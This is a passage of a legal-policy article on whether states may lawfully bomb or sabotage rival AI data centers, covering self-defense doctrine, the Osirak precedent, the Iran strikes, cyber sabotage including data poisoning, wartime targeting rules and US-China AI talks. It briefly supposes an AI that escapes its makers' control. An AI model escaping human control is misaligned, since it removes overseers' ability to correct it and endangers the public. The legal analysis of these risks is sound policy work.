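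Even then, the United States would have to show that an armed attack was coming. Gill would require persuasive evidence that the rival could launch one in the foreseeable future, had taken concrete steps toward it, and could not be stopped any other way. A training run may show that a state is becoming more capable, but not that it plans to attack. Gary Corn and Eric Talbot Jensen, law professors writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, conclude that China's AI development is extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack. They were discussing AI in general, so evidence of a particular plan to use superintelligence against the United States could change the answer.

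The law of self-defense fits a loss of control even less well. The government of the country where the AI was built might have no wish to attack anyone, and might be trying hard to prevent an accident. The rules on self-defense were developed for attacks by states and armed groups, and offer little guidance on software that escapes its makers. A state would therefore struggle to claim self-defense against the danger that most worries Yudkowsky.

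In April 2026 the US State Department's legal adviser made an argument closer to what an attacker would need. In a footnote to a statement defending the war against Iran, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Epic Fury and International Law* (2026), the adviser argued that a state need not wait until an openly hostile enemy has a nuclear missile ready to launch, because the state's last effective chance to act may come before the enemy has the weapon. A government could make the same argument about superintelligence, although neither the United States nor China openly calls for the other's destruction.

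The statement, however, relied on the claim that the United States and Israel were already in an armed conflict with Iran, rather than on imminence. It argued that they therefore did not have to justify each new round of strikes. A reply in Just Security, an online law journal, called this "legally unpersuasive."

The Israeli scholars Amichai Cohen and Yuval Shany had made a similar argument for Israel's first strikes in Just Security's *A New War or a New Stage in an Ongoing War*, but agreed that a purely preventive attack would be unlawful. They found the argument harder to apply to the 2026 war, which followed a ceasefire and serious damage to Iran's nuclear program.

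The United States and China are not in an armed conflict, so neither could use this argument to justify a first strike. But if a series of cyberattacks grew into an armed conflict, each could claim that its later strikes needed no new justification. The law would then restrain them less just as the danger of a wider war was growing.

### Has the rule loosened since Osirak?

Twelve days after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, the UN Security Council condemned the raid as a "clear violation" of the Charter in Resolution 487 (1981). All 15 members, including the United States, voted in favor. The Council told Israel to refrain from further attacks or threats and said Iraq was entitled to redress, but it imposed no sanctions.

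The resolution noted that Iraq had accepted inspections and that the IAEA was satisfied with them. But the Charter also protects states that refuse inspections, and no treaty in force requires states to open their data centers to inspectors. Both points count against any argument that bombing an uninspected data center would be different.

Israel's 2007 raid on Syria's reactor drew little public protest, partly because both governments kept quiet about it. Gill argues that silence does not create a new legal right. The ban on force is widely accepted as a peremptory norm, a rule so basic that states can't make agreements that override it. A new exception would therefore need the acceptance of nearly all states.

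Reactions to the 2025 attacks on Iran were more divided than in 1981. Cohen and Shany note that Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates strongly condemned Israel's attack, while the United States, France and Germany reaffirmed its right to defend itself. In its *Letter dated 27 June 2025*, the US Mission to the UN justified the American strikes as collective self-defense and said their objective was to destroy Iran's enrichment capacity. Iran cited Resolution 487 in its complaint to the UN, according to The New Region's *Iran urges UN to ‘condemn’ Israeli, US attacks on nuclear sites* (2025).

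In March 2026 the Security Council voted 13 to 0, with China and Russia abstaining, to demand that Iran stop attacking the Gulf states. The resolution did not mention the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, as AFP's *UN Security Council demands Iran halt attacks on Gulf states* (2026) reported. The United States can veto any resolution against itself, so the omission is poor evidence that the law has changed. But it does suggest that a powerful state can break the rule without being formally condemned.

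Gill also discusses attacks that other states might excuse without accepting them as lawful. Possible examples are the American naval quarantine of Cuba in 1962, NATO's bombing campaign over Kosovo in 1999 and perhaps the 2007 raid. In each case there was almost no prospect of a negotiated settlement, and the attacker used no more force than the emergency required. Other states would be most likely to tolerate an attack on an AI project if it hit one remote site after the owner had ignored warnings and refused to negotiate. Attacking during negotiations, as the United States and Israel did in Iran, would make tolerance much less likely.

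### Sabotage that breaks equipment

International law has no general rule against cyber sabotage, just as it has none against spying. According to Corn and Jensen, the legality of sabotage depends on its effects and the saboteur's aim. They think poisoning data (corrupting the material an AI learns from) would probably not count as a use of force. Wrecking chips or cooling equipment comes closer, because a bomb could do the same damage. Many lawyers think Stuxnet was a use of force because it broke centrifuges, but when Corn and Jensen wrote, no state had formally said so.

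Sabotage that falls short of force may still break the rule against intervention, which forbids a state from coercing another over matters that state is entitled to decide for itself. Sabotage meant to make a rival government abandon a project would probably be coercive, while secretly slowing its research might not be. This is a problem for MAIM, which relies on deterrence, because sabotage meant as a warning is more likely to be unlawful than sabotage that nobody notices.

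States may sometimes answer another state's breach of international law with a countermeasure, an otherwise illegal response that stops short of force. AI research breaks no international rule today, so rivals have no grounds for countermeasures against it. But if a treaty banned large training runs and a member secretly began one, the other members might lawfully sabotage it without using force.

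### Data centers as targets in wartime

Once a war has begun, a separate body of law allows each side to attack only military objectives, regardless of who started the war. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that a data center qualifies as one if it makes an effective contribution to military action and damaging it would bring a definite military advantage at the time.

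| What the data center does | Is it a lawful target? |
|---|---|
| Stores military intelligence or runs AI for current operations | Usually |
| Stores personnel records for civilian officials with no military role | No |
| Once trained a military AI, but has no current or planned military use | No |
| Belongs to a company with a military contract, but does no military work itself | No |
| Serves both the armed forces and civilians | Usually, if the attacker also meets the rules on civilian harm |

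The prevailing view is that an attacker in doubt about a site's status must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the strikes on Amazon's data centers were meant to identify the sites' role in supporting enemy forces, but an attacker has to establish that role before it attacks.

A company building superintelligence for commercial use would therefore be running a civilian site, however dangerous its work. The site might become a lawful target before the model was finished if the armed forces had firm plans to use the model there. But that would make it a lawful target only in an existing war, and would not justify starting one.

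Many data centers serve both military and civilian users. The lawyer Castellanos-Jankiewicz told The Intercept (2026) that, under the dominant legal view, an entire facility can become a military objective once it contributes effectively to military action. Even then, the attacker must not cause civilian harm that is excessive relative to the military advantage it expects.

Governments disagree about what counts as civilian harm. The United States and Israel hold that an attacker need not count damage to civilian parts of a building that is a military objective. The International Committee of the Red Cross says the attacker must count this damage, and should use a less destructive method if one is feasible, such as a cyberattack on particular servers. On either view, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths caused by a loss of medical services, but not the inconvenience of losing access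 to a bank account.

If the military can keep using backup copies elsewhere, destroying one site brings little advantage, so the attacker has less to weigh against the harm to civilians.

States at war must take feasible steps to protect their own civilians, which can include moving military computing to separate buildings. That would protect ordinary users, but it would also show an enemy which buildings to hit.

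### Who could authorize an attack?

The Security Council can authorize force against a threat that is not imminent. Governments with good evidence that an AI project endangered everyone could therefore bring their case to the Council while there was still time to act. But the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto a resolution, so the Council could not authorize an attack on an American or Chinese data center without that country's consent.

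| Source of authority | What it could permit | Which projects it would not reach |
|---|---|---|
| One state acting alone | Self-defense against an actual or, on most views, an imminent armed attack | Nearly all of them, on present evidence |
| Security Council mandate | Force against anything the Council considers a threat to peace | Those that a permanent member protects |
| Treaty with advance consent | Enforcement against members on terms they have accepted | Those in countries that never joined |

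A treaty binds only the states that accept it, so its members cannot use it to waive another country's right to be free from attack. The UN Charter also takes priority over other treaties when their obligations conflict. The members of MIRI's proposed treaty would therefore need a Security Council mandate or a valid claim of self-defense before bombing a data center in a country outside it.

The treaty could still make a mandate easier to obtain. If the United States and China both belonged, neither would be likely to veto action against an outsider, although Russia, Britain or France still could. Members could also agree in advance to let inspectors shut down their chips, which would avoid most of the legal problems that bombing raises. Advance consent to military force is more doubtful, because a government accused of cheating might withdraw it.

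### Would advocates accept a strike on their own country?

In an online discussion of Yudkowsky's 2023 article, a reader asked whether supporters would want an American data center bombed if China and Russia joined the ban and the United States refused. Several said yes, at least if diplomacy failed. One compared the case to an American program to build a bioweapon that killed everyone it infected. This supporter argued that other countries would be entitled to attack the laboratories if the United States ignored the rest of the world's pleas to stop.

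These supporters are at least consistent. The bioweapon analogy is less persuasive to governments that do not believe superintelligence is that dangerous. They would see a foreign power bombing a private company over a disputed forecast, and it would be hard to get them to accept the same rule themselves.

When the Security Council condemned the Osirak raid in 1981, it also called on Israel, which had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, to open its own nuclear facilities to inspection. A state that bombed a rival's AI project while continuing its own would invite the same complaint.

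This objection applies more strongly to Stokes's plan to stop China from reaching AGI first than to plans that would bind every country, or to MAIM, which in principle applies to both sides. An American president who claimed a right to strike before China finished a dangerous AI would give Chinese leaders an argument for bombing data centers in Texas. The double standard makes other countries much less likely to accept an attack as legitimate, though it does not prove that the attack would fail to prevent a catastrophe.

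### What governments have said and done

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda published in July 2026, suggests that the United States had not yet settled how to deter attacks on its own AI. Its top-ranked priority is a national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging critical AI assets. The agenda draws on consultations with more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society.

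Such a strategy would work against MAIM by discouraging the sabotage it relies on. Stokes's call for a scenario exercise the following month also suggests that Washington had no established public policy. There is less evidence about China's plans. Either government may have prepared attacks in secret, but a plan cannot deter a rival that doesn't know about it.

The United States and China have publicly moved toward talks. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for dealing with AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

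Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. China's account said that AI should remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

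Human involvement in military decisions would not stop a company from starting an intelligence recursion. The incident channel may be more useful, because American officials could use it to explain an accident like the one at Hugging Face if the victim were a Chinese company. The dialogue could also become the regular talks that Hendrycks and Khoja hope states will use to clarify their red lines.
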